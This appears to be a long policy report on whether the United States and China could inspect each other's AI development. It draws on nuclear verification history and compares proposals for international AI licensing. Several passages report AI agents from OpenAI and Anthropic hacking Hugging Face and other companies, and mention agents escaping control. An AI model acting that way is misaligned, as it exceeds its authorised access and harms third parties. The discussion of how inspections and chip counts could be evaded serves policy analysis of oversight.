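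Both had noticed that governments would rather make promises than let in inspectors. The world's nuclear-weapon-free zones have 114 members, while ABACC has two. The directors were explaining a single success, so their three conditions may describe what helped Argentina and Brazil rather than what every pair of rivals needs. The United States and China currently meet none of them.

Peixoto said that technical groups had to make Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear systems compatible before politicians could decide to create ABACC. The United States and China have no common register of AI chips, no shared unit for measuring compute and no agreed test for a dangerous model. Their hardware is also diverging. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy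 under American licences. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. Inspectors would need reliable performance figures for both countries' chips. Engineers could probably settle these technical matters in a year or two, which makes this the easiest of the three conditions to meet.

### What the two governments have agreed

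Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and officials held separate talks on AI.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start new talks on AI safety |
| 20 September | Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in the United States | First session of the AI dialogue |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agreement on another session and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
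| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI |

Official accounts contradict a news aggregator's reports that the presidents signed an AI "safety pact" in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes only an agreement to launch talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, notes that the Washington summit also ended without a formal AI agreement.

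The September session was the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The trade talks give the new dialogue a regular schedule and senior negotiators, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

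Bessent said he wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for hackers who don't work for any government, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial paper 信報財經新聞. He cited OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed OpenAI's managers.

Neither the White House nor China's State Council mentioned inspection in their brief official statements after Xi's visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council as promising it "in November 2026".

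It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent described a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention such a session in the remarks Reuters reported after his return, and neither did the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.

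The understanding on military decisions also rests mainly on Bessent's account. In the Chinese version, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military operations. Even if both presidents meant the same thing, nobody can check their promise by visiting a data centre.

### Confidence between two presidents

Trump and Xi have become friendlier. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump to Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make the new stability last (ABC News, 2026, *China and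 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips again, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations.

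Trump told Xi that the United States and China would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. The nuclear understandings between Argentina and Brazil were more durable and survived when presidents from opposition parties took over in both countries. The Argentine and Brazilian armed forces had also stopped treating each other as the main threat, whereas American and Chinese forces still prepare for a possible war over Taiwan.

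### Has either side shown that it would accept inspection?

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that Trump's officials were discussing guardrails with China while he rejected them in public. This leaves room for a limited agreement, though Trump could easily disown it.

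Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says it will keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. China already accepts some foreign inspection. Since 1997 it has belonged to the treaty banning chemical weapons, under which inspectors visit chemical plants. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though its version requires much less than the model for other states.

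China has also let American inspectors read Chinese companies' audit papers. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges unless the US audit regulator could inspect their auditors. China had resisted such inspections for more than a decade, but the two countries' regulators signed an agreement in August 2022. That autumn, more than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms, one of them from the mainland. The Americans chose which audits to examine and saw the complete papers.

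This case falls well short of mutual AI inspection, because no Chinese inspectors went to the United States in return and an auditor's papers are much less sensitive than an AI company's code. But China dropped its objection because its companies wanted American capital, much as Euratom's founders accepted inspection because they wanted American uranium.

Advanced chips might give the United States similar leverage over AI. It could license better chips for Chinese data centres that let American inspectors confirm where the chips are. This is an inference from the audit case, and American policy is moving the other way. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improve, and Bessent's remark about how few orders there were for the H200 suggests that China may already want American chips less than it did.

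### The Koreas agreed before they had settled the details

At almost the same time as Argentina and Brazil, North and South Korea promised to inspect each other. In a declaration of 31 December 1991, both renounced nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Each side could choose places to inspect in the other's territory, but the other side had to agree to each choice. The declaration took effect in February 1992 and left the inspection procedures to a joint commission.

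The commission met repeatedly that year without agreeing on them. South Korea wanted equal numbers of inspections on both sides, including some at short notice and at military sites. North Korea rejected short-notice inspections. It wanted access to the American bases in the South, where the United States had kept nuclear weapons until 1991, and offered to open its nuclear centre at Yongbyon in return. The talks collapsed as South Korea and the United States prepared to resume a large military exercise, and neither Korea ever inspected the other.

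The IAEA began inspecting North Korea in 1992, and its samples indicated that the country had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea responded the next month by announcing that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA had found evidence of cheating while the two Koreas were still arguing about procedure. The United States and China would have no global inspectorate to fall back on if their own arrangement stalled.

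Dunlap thinks ABACC's model is unlikely to work where one rival has nuclear weapons and the other does not, as in Korea today. That difference explains less about what happened in 1992, when North Korea had not yet tested a bomb. It mattered more then that North Korea apparently had something to hide and that the declaration let either side block any inspection it disliked. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had given themselves 45 days to start. An agreement between the United States and China that left the choice of sites for later could fail as the Korean one did.

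Dunlap also wonders whether two nuclear-armed rivals such as India and Pakistan could set up something like ABACC. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, as part of a promise not to attack those sites, but neither has the right to check the other's list. The exchanges have continued through several military clashes, which suggests that rivals can keep sharing information even when they are far from accepting inspection.

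### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other far less than Argentina and Brazil did, but they inspected each other in great detail. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Soviet governments had long rejected inspection on their territory as a cover for spying, until Mikhail Gorbachev reversed that policy.

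Each country declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and the other's inspectors then counted them. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A quota limits spying and disruption, because a government has to save its visits for the sites it doubts most.

Each side could also keep up to 30 resident monitors outside one of the other's factories. The American monitors lived at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One of its stages looked much like a stage of a banned missile, so the monitors checked vehicles and containers at the factory gate that were big enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet monitors did the same outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

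Resident monitors could count chips leaving a factory in much the same way, though chips are much easier to hide than missiles. Most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so any agreement to put Chinese inspectors in Taiwanese factories would also raise questions unrelated to AI. Counting the chips when they arrive at American data centres would be less thorough but far easier to negotiate.

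### Counting warheads under covers

New START, a treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened it but could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

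This sampling was rather thin. Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

in a year, and about 79 per cent over three years. That was probably good enough for arsenals that changed slowly, since a few extra warheads would not have altered the balance between the two countries. AI developers can release several generations of models in three years, so a quota for AI inspections would need to give a high chance of detection within months.

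The two countries carried out 328 inspections before they paused them in 2020 because of Covid. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later without inspections having resumed. This was mainly because of the war in Ukraine rather than any quarrel about what the inspectors had found.

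A crisis over Taiwan could end American and Chinese inspections just as suddenly, and the loss would do more harm. When Russia shut out American inspectors, the United States could still count Russian missile silos and submarines by satellite. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years, although the treaty's ban on missiles was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under an AI agreement should last as long as the limits they support.

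Confidence seems to be the one ABACC condition of the three that rivals can partly do without. Relations between the superpowers were improving in 1987, but each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They accepted inspectors because both wanted the missiles gone and neither would take the other's word that they were gone. The United States and China have not yet agreed on anything in AI that both want to limit that much.

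### What arms control suggests for AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines what this record implies for AI. It considers rules on training large models with specialised chips, and assumes that devices built into the chips would help show whether a developer had followed the rules. Inspectors would check that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with the devices.

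Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear safeguards that states already accept.

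According to the study, two preparations matter most. Engineers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments would need to build a modest inspection system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly if a crisis made them more willing to accept inspection. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and nuclear safeguards began with research reactors.

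Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one successful nuclear system faced something as hard. This is a reasonable test for each difficulty alone, but an AI agreement might face all of them together. The superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases, but they did not also have to protect the secrets of dozens of competing companies. The strongest nuclear systems also succeeded with the help of spies and satellites, not through inspectors alone. If satellites can see less at AI sites, inspectors will have to do more of the checking.

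The study also predicted that governments would resist expensive checks, because AI security was a low priority in 2023. That has changed somewhat, since the American and Chinese presidents now discuss it. But so far they have agreed only to talk about the risks, which requires little of them.

### Limits, hotlines or shared tests?

People who want the dialogue to produce limits on AI can start with modest requirements. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Baker gives examples of stricter rules, such as requiring developers to stop training a model once it reaches a set level of cyberattack ability on an objective test. Rules like these would give inspectors something to check. But neither government is likely to accept a burdensome limit without inspection, and neither has much reason to admit inspectors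 until there is a limit to verify.

Others concentrate on crisis communication. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI emergency. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, thought both sides might begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Crisis communication is the more realistic programme for the next year, because the governments have already agreed on an incident channel and can use it without giving up any AI work.

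An incident channel could also create a need for evidence. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network and the US government used the channel to say it was an accident. China would have only the Americans' word for it. The company's logs or an interview with its engineers could make the claim more believable. A right to see selected records after an incident would be much narrower than a right to inspect data centres, but it would introduce the idea of checking the other side's claims. This is an inference, and neither government has proposed such a right.

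Some Chinese authors favour narrow technical cooperation, and Dong's repeatable tests of dangerous abilities would suit it. The American plan to share testing methods, which Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting, is similar. Shared tests would help meet the first of ABACC's conditions without opening any site to foreigners. But a test that measures how well a model can attack computer networks may also help someone build a model that is better at it, so the two sides would probably have to start with tests for less sensitive abilities.

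Former officials told Chow that another reason for talks is the insight they offer the United States into China's progress and weaknesses. This may persuade doubters in Washington, but Chinese security officials will fear that inspections would give the United States the same insight.

A trial would be a sensible next step after shared tests. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each side's scientists used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests had not yet come into force, partly because the two countries distrusted each other's measurements. After the trial they agreed on new rules for checking compliance, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

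For AI, each country could offer one data centre with older chips and no secret models. The other side's inspectors would count the chips, fit seals and return at short notice a few months later. Both countries would learn whether the methods worked and how each government behaved when foreign inspectors asked awkward questions, but not whether the other country was building a dangerous model.

### Inspectors or spies?

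The risk of spying is the most serious objection to inspection between the two countries. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned shortly before the Shenzhen summit over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the allegations did not come up at the presidents' meeting, but members of Congress would raise them if the government proposed to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

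The harm an inspector could do depends on the access they are given. An inspector who counts chips learns the size of a site and perhaps how its owner arranges the cooling and network. One who reads training records may learn how to build a better model. One with a few minutes at an unlocked server could copy valuable files or plant a device that sends them out later. Baker therefore treats sabotage and spying as one problem.

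New START's covers suggest one solution. Inspectors could read serial numbers and seals through openings in locked racks, accompanied by the hosts and without phones or storage devices. Because the hosts might still worry about the inspectors' equipment, the inspectors could bring two identical instruments, let the hosts pick one to take apart, and use the other. The hosts would find a hidden transmitter half the time if only one instrument had it, and always if both did.

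These precautions work well for counting hardware but badly for reviewing code or interviewing researchers. An early agreement should therefore leave code out, even though inspectors would then learn little about what the chips were used for.

Both governments can already try to steal AI secrets by hacking or recruiting employees, and keeping inspectors out would not stop that. A known inspector who is escorted everywhere is easier to watch than an employee secretly working for a foreign service. A closely supervised visit would probably add little to the existing risk, but the added risk isn't zero, and politicians would take the blame for a theft by an inspector they had let in.

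### A leader, a follower and a list of chips

Bessent believes that China's chip industry is many years behind and that the United States must stay ahead. If China is that far behind, a limit on training would constrain American companies first, and they would see it as giving away their lead. China might also object, because a limit that froze both countries' positions would keep it in second place. Argentina and Brazil faced the same difficulty until Brazil also learned to enrich uranium.

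The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty despite their unequal strength. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Soviet leaders thought the larger sacrifice was worth making to remove the American missiles, some of which could reach their country within minutes. A similar bargain over AI would require each side to believe that the other's unrestrained development was dangerous enough to justify restraining its own. Inspectors can check unequal limits as easily as equal ones, so inequality makes limits harder to agree on but not harder to inspect.

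Export controls would make the first declarations especially awkward, because smugglers have brought restricted American chips into China. If China listed every chip in its data centres, American prosecutors could use the list to help trace the smugglers who supplied China, and the Commerce Department could use it to help close the smuggling routes. China would probably leave the smuggled chips off the list, so the inventory would be false from the start. The United States could address this by promising not to use the declarations to enforce past controls, though that promise would be unpopular in Washington.

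### Military sites and private owners

Neither country is likely to let the other into its military data centres, so an agreement would probably need a defence exemption like Euratom's. The two countries could make the exemption harder to abuse by declaring how many chips went to exempt sites, without saying what the chips were used for. If inspectors had tracked the chips from the factory or port, they could at least see whether a large and growing share was going to those sites.

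That would set an upper limit on secret military computing, though the limit could be high. It would also reveal something about each country's military plans. During the Cold War the superpowers shared comparable information when they told each other where their missiles were, but they did so to support limits on those missiles. Under an agreement on civilian AI, each country would be asked to disclose military information without getting any military limit in return.

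Private ownership is easier to deal with. The plant in Magna where Soviet monitors lived belonged to Hercules, an American company. Governments have also worked out how to inspect companies under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. If an American company refuses to admit the inspectors, the US government can apply to a court for a warrant. But when Congress passed the law to carry out the treaty in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and barred samples from leaving the country for analysis.

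Those conditions show how a legislature might weaken an AI agreement. If the American president could refuse any inspection on security grounds, China would surely demand the same right, and both could use it at the sites that mattered most. Negotiators could limit the number of refusals each year, or require a country that refused a visit to provide other evidence. The Korean declaration had no such limit on either side's power to object.

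### Finding enough inspectors

ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industry, and an AI inspectorate could not easily do the same. A Chinese engineer who knew enough to question staff at an American AI company would probably work for one of its competitors, or return to one after the visit. The same would be true of American engineers inspecting Chinese companies. Companies would be right to refuse these inspectors access to their research.

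Inspectors who count chips do not need to know how to train a model. A technician can learn to read serial numbers, test seals and recognise a replaced component. The US government set up an agency for INF Treaty inspections in January 1988, and its teams were inspecting Soviet missile sites that July. Many of the inspectors were military officers and linguists who had never inspected anything similar.

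The number of inspectors needed would also be manageable. If each country declared 50 large sites, and pairs of inspectors from the other country visited each site four times a year for two days, each side would spend 800 person-days a year at the sites. ABACC spent 543 inside nuclear plants in 2024. Its inspectors worked about 2.25 days for every day in a plant, including travel, preparation and reports. At that rate, each side would need about 1,800 days of work a year, or nine full-time inspectors working 200 days each.

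Auditing code and training records would be much harder to staff. Each audit might take weeks, and the few people able to do it can earn far more at an AI company. Governments could recruit academics, retired engineers and staff of public research institutes, and bar them from joining a competitor for some years afterwards, but would have to pay them well to accept that restriction. The auditors' knowledge would also begin to go out of date as soon as they left the industry.

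## Could inspection by two states grow into licensing by many?

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre and count 5,200 chips where the company declared 5,000. They can report that the declaration was wrong, but somebody else has to decide whether the company may keep training its model.

An inspector reports whether a declaration is true, whereas a licensing authority decides whether an activity may go ahead. The authority therefore needs a standard for judging applications and the legal power to refuse them.

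ABACC cannot grant or revoke licences. If its inspectors found undeclared uranium at a Brazilian plant, Brazil's regulator would decide whether the plant kept its licence. Euratom has more authority, because the European Commission can punish operators directly, but national authorities still issue the licences. While Britain belonged to Euratom, the French-designed reactor planned for Hinkley Point in England still had to pass a British assessment that took about five years. The nuclear record shows how inspection spreads from a few countries to many, but gives no example of inspection turning into a common licence.

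### How a two-country system could widen

Working methods would be the easiest thing for other countries to borrow. The United States and China would train the first AI inspectors and learn which seals, sensors and sampling plans worked. The IAEA borrowed from ABACC in this way when it adopted ABACC's audit software in 2004.

The rules could also become a template, because negotiators like to start from a text that other governments have already accepted. The Quadripartite Agreement of 1991, for example, reused much of Euratom's 1973 agreement with the IAEA.

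Getting other states to join is harder. Euratom grew from six members to 27 mainly because countries that wanted to join the European Union had to join Euratom too. ABACC had no comparable benefit to offer and still has two members after 35 years. An AI inspectorate would probably need to offer newcomers something they want, such as advanced chips.

A global body could also add its own checks, as the IAEA did in Euratom's members in 1977 and in Argentina and Brazil in 1994. The IAEA already existed in both cases, whereas governments would have to create a world inspectorate for AI.

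### How it could stall

The United States and China might prefer to keep inspection between themselves. American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles for years without including Britain, France or China. A two-country arrangement on AI could reassure each government about the other, but other countries would have to trust both without inspecting either.

The United States and China might also treat their arrangement as a substitute for wider rules, much as Argentina and Brazil used ABACC in 2011 to win an exception from the Additional Protocol. If other governments asked for global inspection, the two could answer that they already had inspectors.

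The system could also collapse if relations between the two states broke down, as New START inspections did. The collapse would also harm any other countries that had come to rely on the results. A regulator in Japan that accepted American and Chinese inspection reports as evidence for its own licences would suddenly lose that evidence. Inspectors employed by an independent body could at least keep working in the countries that still admitted them.

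In the nuclear case, methods and legal texts spread more easily than membership. This suggests that a bilateral AI agreement would be more likely to influence a wider system than to become one.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a better model for licences that cross borders. National authorities license pilots and airlines, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and audits the authorities. China recognises a foreign flight crew's licences if the country that issued them meets those standards. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short.

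Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar system with four parts:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and licenses its own companies.
3. The organisation audits each state's rules and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the states that pass.
4. Certified states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

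The proposal would create separate licences for models, companies and data centres. A developer would need one for any model that took more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, and a data centre would need one if it had more than about 1,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A data centre just too small to need a licence could therefore train a model that needs one. Trager and colleagues want data centres to report such training so that nobody can hide a run by splitting it between sites. They also expect regulators to revise the threshold for models.

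National regulators would also help to protect secrets, because foreign officials would audit the regulator and not the company. But setting the standards can require secret knowledge. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the computing threshold would need to fall, and the US government could not easily explain why without revealing that the discovery existed.

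Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would save them the cost of building a technical agency. The countries would still impose any penalties themselves.

To strengthen enforcement, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that have put the trade restrictions into law. Members would then enforce the rules by default and would have to change their laws to stop. The drawback is that if one large market leaves, others could follow. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a country's AI companies 10 per cent of their income, and that they earn 40 per cent of it in certified countries. Certification is worth the cost, but if the largest market leaves and that share falls to 8 per cent, it costs more than it brings in. The country may then leave too, which makes membership less valuable for the rest.

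The import ban is the weakest part of the design. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a pump with an uncertified model. Controls on chip exports would be easier to enforce, since chips are physical goods and few companies make the best ones.

### An agency that starts without China

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, relies more heavily on chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He describes four institutions: national regulation, an International AI Agency, an agreement on chip exports, and a joint project to build frontier AI, led by the United States and its allies.

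Under national regulation, companies would first notify their government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval before training and again before release. The agency would then bring the national systems into line in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test a new generation of models.
2. The institutes set up ways to share data and test models together.
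3. Governments agree on common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency monitors compliance, first by checking published documents and later by remote technical means.
5. Inspectors carry out trial visits to data centres.

Belfield leaves inspections until last because they are politically contentious, and points out that the IAEA's standard agreement came more than a decade after its founding. A plan that began with American and Chinese inspectors would reverse this order. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of rivalry, spying and Chinese objections to the chip controls.

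Only states that met the agency's standards could buy large numbers of advanced chips. This incentive works only while frontier AI depends on chips that a few allied countries control. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, weakened that dependence. The offer may already appeal less to China than it did when he wrote in 2024, given China's small orders for the H200.

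The agency would inspect companies and data centres, while the organisation in Trager and colleagues' proposal would audit regulators. Auditing regulators fits a licensing system better, because it leaves each licence with a national authority that can enforce it. But outsiders would depend heavily on what the American regulator told them about American companies. Chinese inspectors could check some of those statements by counting chips, and American inspectors could do the same in China. Neither proposal gives bilateral inspectors this job, but it may be the most useful thing they could do for a wider system.

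### Which layers exist in 2026?

The US government began to control the release of frontier models in the summer of 2026 without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress describes the events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June an executive order created a voluntary review and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July officials cleared a broad release.

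The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could stop foreign inspectors from testing American models.

The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog said export-control law was poorly suited to restricting models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June decision for following no formal test or agreed threshold. A foreign regulator could not sensibly honour an approval without knowing what tests the model had to pass.

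The June order already provides for part of a better system by telling security agencies to build a benchmark of cyberattack ability. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need such a measure. But the benchmark is classified, so the government would have to reveal some of it before China or anyone else could adopt the same standard.

The people who understand the models also lack the power to stop them, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release.

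China has fewer legal obstacles to refusing permission. It already reviews AI services before deployment to control their output. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks China could easily adapt this review to safety. In July he also thought China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, regards China's registration process as a licensing system with a state veto.

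A veto over political content would not give other countries evidence of safety, though. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and that responsibility is spread across many ministries and security agencies. China would need to give one of them both the expertise and the authority, or find a reliable way to connect those that have the expertise with those that have the authority.

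The European Commission has the clearest published powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. Euratom's inspectors, who also work for the Commission, cannot impose fines.

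In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is not licensing, because a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can step in only after the release, when someone may already have copied or misused the model.

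The Commission has started to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches in this case (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The outcome will matter for any wider system, because an agent can do harm while a company is still testing it, before the company puts anything on the European market.

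Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose AI by 2030.

Private evaluators also test AI models. One of them, METR, is a non-profit that began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. Trager and colleagues mention that the Center had evaluated systems from Anthropic and OpenAI by 2023. Anthropic has since given METR access much like that of its own staff.

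METR depends on Anthropic for this access and has no power to stop a release. A foreign government would probably have to accept METR's judgement without seeing the company's secrets. But METR's staff are learning how to examine an AI company from the inside, and public inspectors will need that skill.

| Layer | Can it stop a release beforehand? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US release controls | Yes, in practice | No licensing law, and secret criteria |
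| China's review | Yes | Designed for content, with no clear evaluator of dangerous abilities |
| European Commission | No, it can restrict or recall a model afterwards | Small staff and disputed reach |
| METR at Anthropic | No | It depends on the company for access |

The European Commission is the best candidate for a regional layer, since its powers are public, rest on legislation and apply in 27 countries. The United States and China matter more, because their companies build most of the leading models, but neither yet has a licence that another country could rely on.

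### From counting chips to a common licence

The following hypothetical sequence starts with the bilateral checks that the United States and China might accept and ends with something like the certification system that Trager and colleagues propose.

1. **Counting.** Each country lets the other's inspectors count chips at some declared sites. The two presidents have to agree on the sites and the number of visits before they sign, since the Korean agreement of 1991 failed after leaving such details for later. A crisis over Taiwan could end the visits at any time.

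2. **A common test.** Officials choose a size of training run above which a model needs testing, and a test for one dangerous ability, such as help with making biological weapons. Each government has to decide how much of its testing knowledge to share. The effort fails if either concludes that the test would teach the other too much.

3. **Two national licences.** Congress gives an agency the power to refuse a release, and China gives one body the same power on safety grounds. Congress might not act, or might let the president overrule the agency in secret. American courts could also object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing of them should include free-speech protections anyway.

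4. **Recognition.** Each regulator accepts the other's licence as proof that a model has passed the common test. To do so, it must trust the other regulator to refuse its own country's companies. Inspectors could help by repeating the test on a few models chosen at random. If one country approved a model that then caused a serious accident, recognition would probably end.

5. **Opening.** Other countries join, including those that make chips or host large data centres. The founders have to give newcomers a real say in the standards. One option is to copy the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology but also includes others. If the United States and China keep a veto over everything, many governments will stay out.

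6. **Certification.** An international body audits every member's regulator, and members stop selling advanced chips to countries that fail. Each member has to accept that the body might fail its own regulator. The system could unravel if a large market left.

If the six stages were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 26 per cent. In practice, success at one stage would make the next more likely, but the calculation shows that a long sequence can easily fail even when each stage is likely to succeed. It would still be worth starting, because each stage has some value even if the next one fails. Two countries that never got beyond counting chips would know more about each other's computing power than they do now.

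The third stage looks hardest for the United States, because it requires Congress to pass a law. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems. The fourth stage is probably hardest for the two countries together. MacCarthy's proposal would make it a little easier by having a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models from both countries against those standards. Each government would then have to trust the auditors more than it trusted the other's regulator.

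A state could recognise a foreign licence without opening its market. The United States could accept that a Chinese model had passed the safety test and still ban it from government computers for fear of spying.

### What about everyone else?

Countries without frontier AI could object that a licence designed by the United States and China is unfair, as Argentina and Brazil once said of the NPT. The two countries would decide which models were too dangerous for others to build, after building the most capable ones themselves. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement would attract this criticism, and expects chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access.

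The complaint became more practical in June 2026, when an American order cut off foreign customers, who had no say in it, from two of Anthropic's models. MacCarthy doubts that the United States could now persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when they might lose access to American ones overnight. Asia Society thinks the order may have pushed governments towards "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that no foreign government can switch off.

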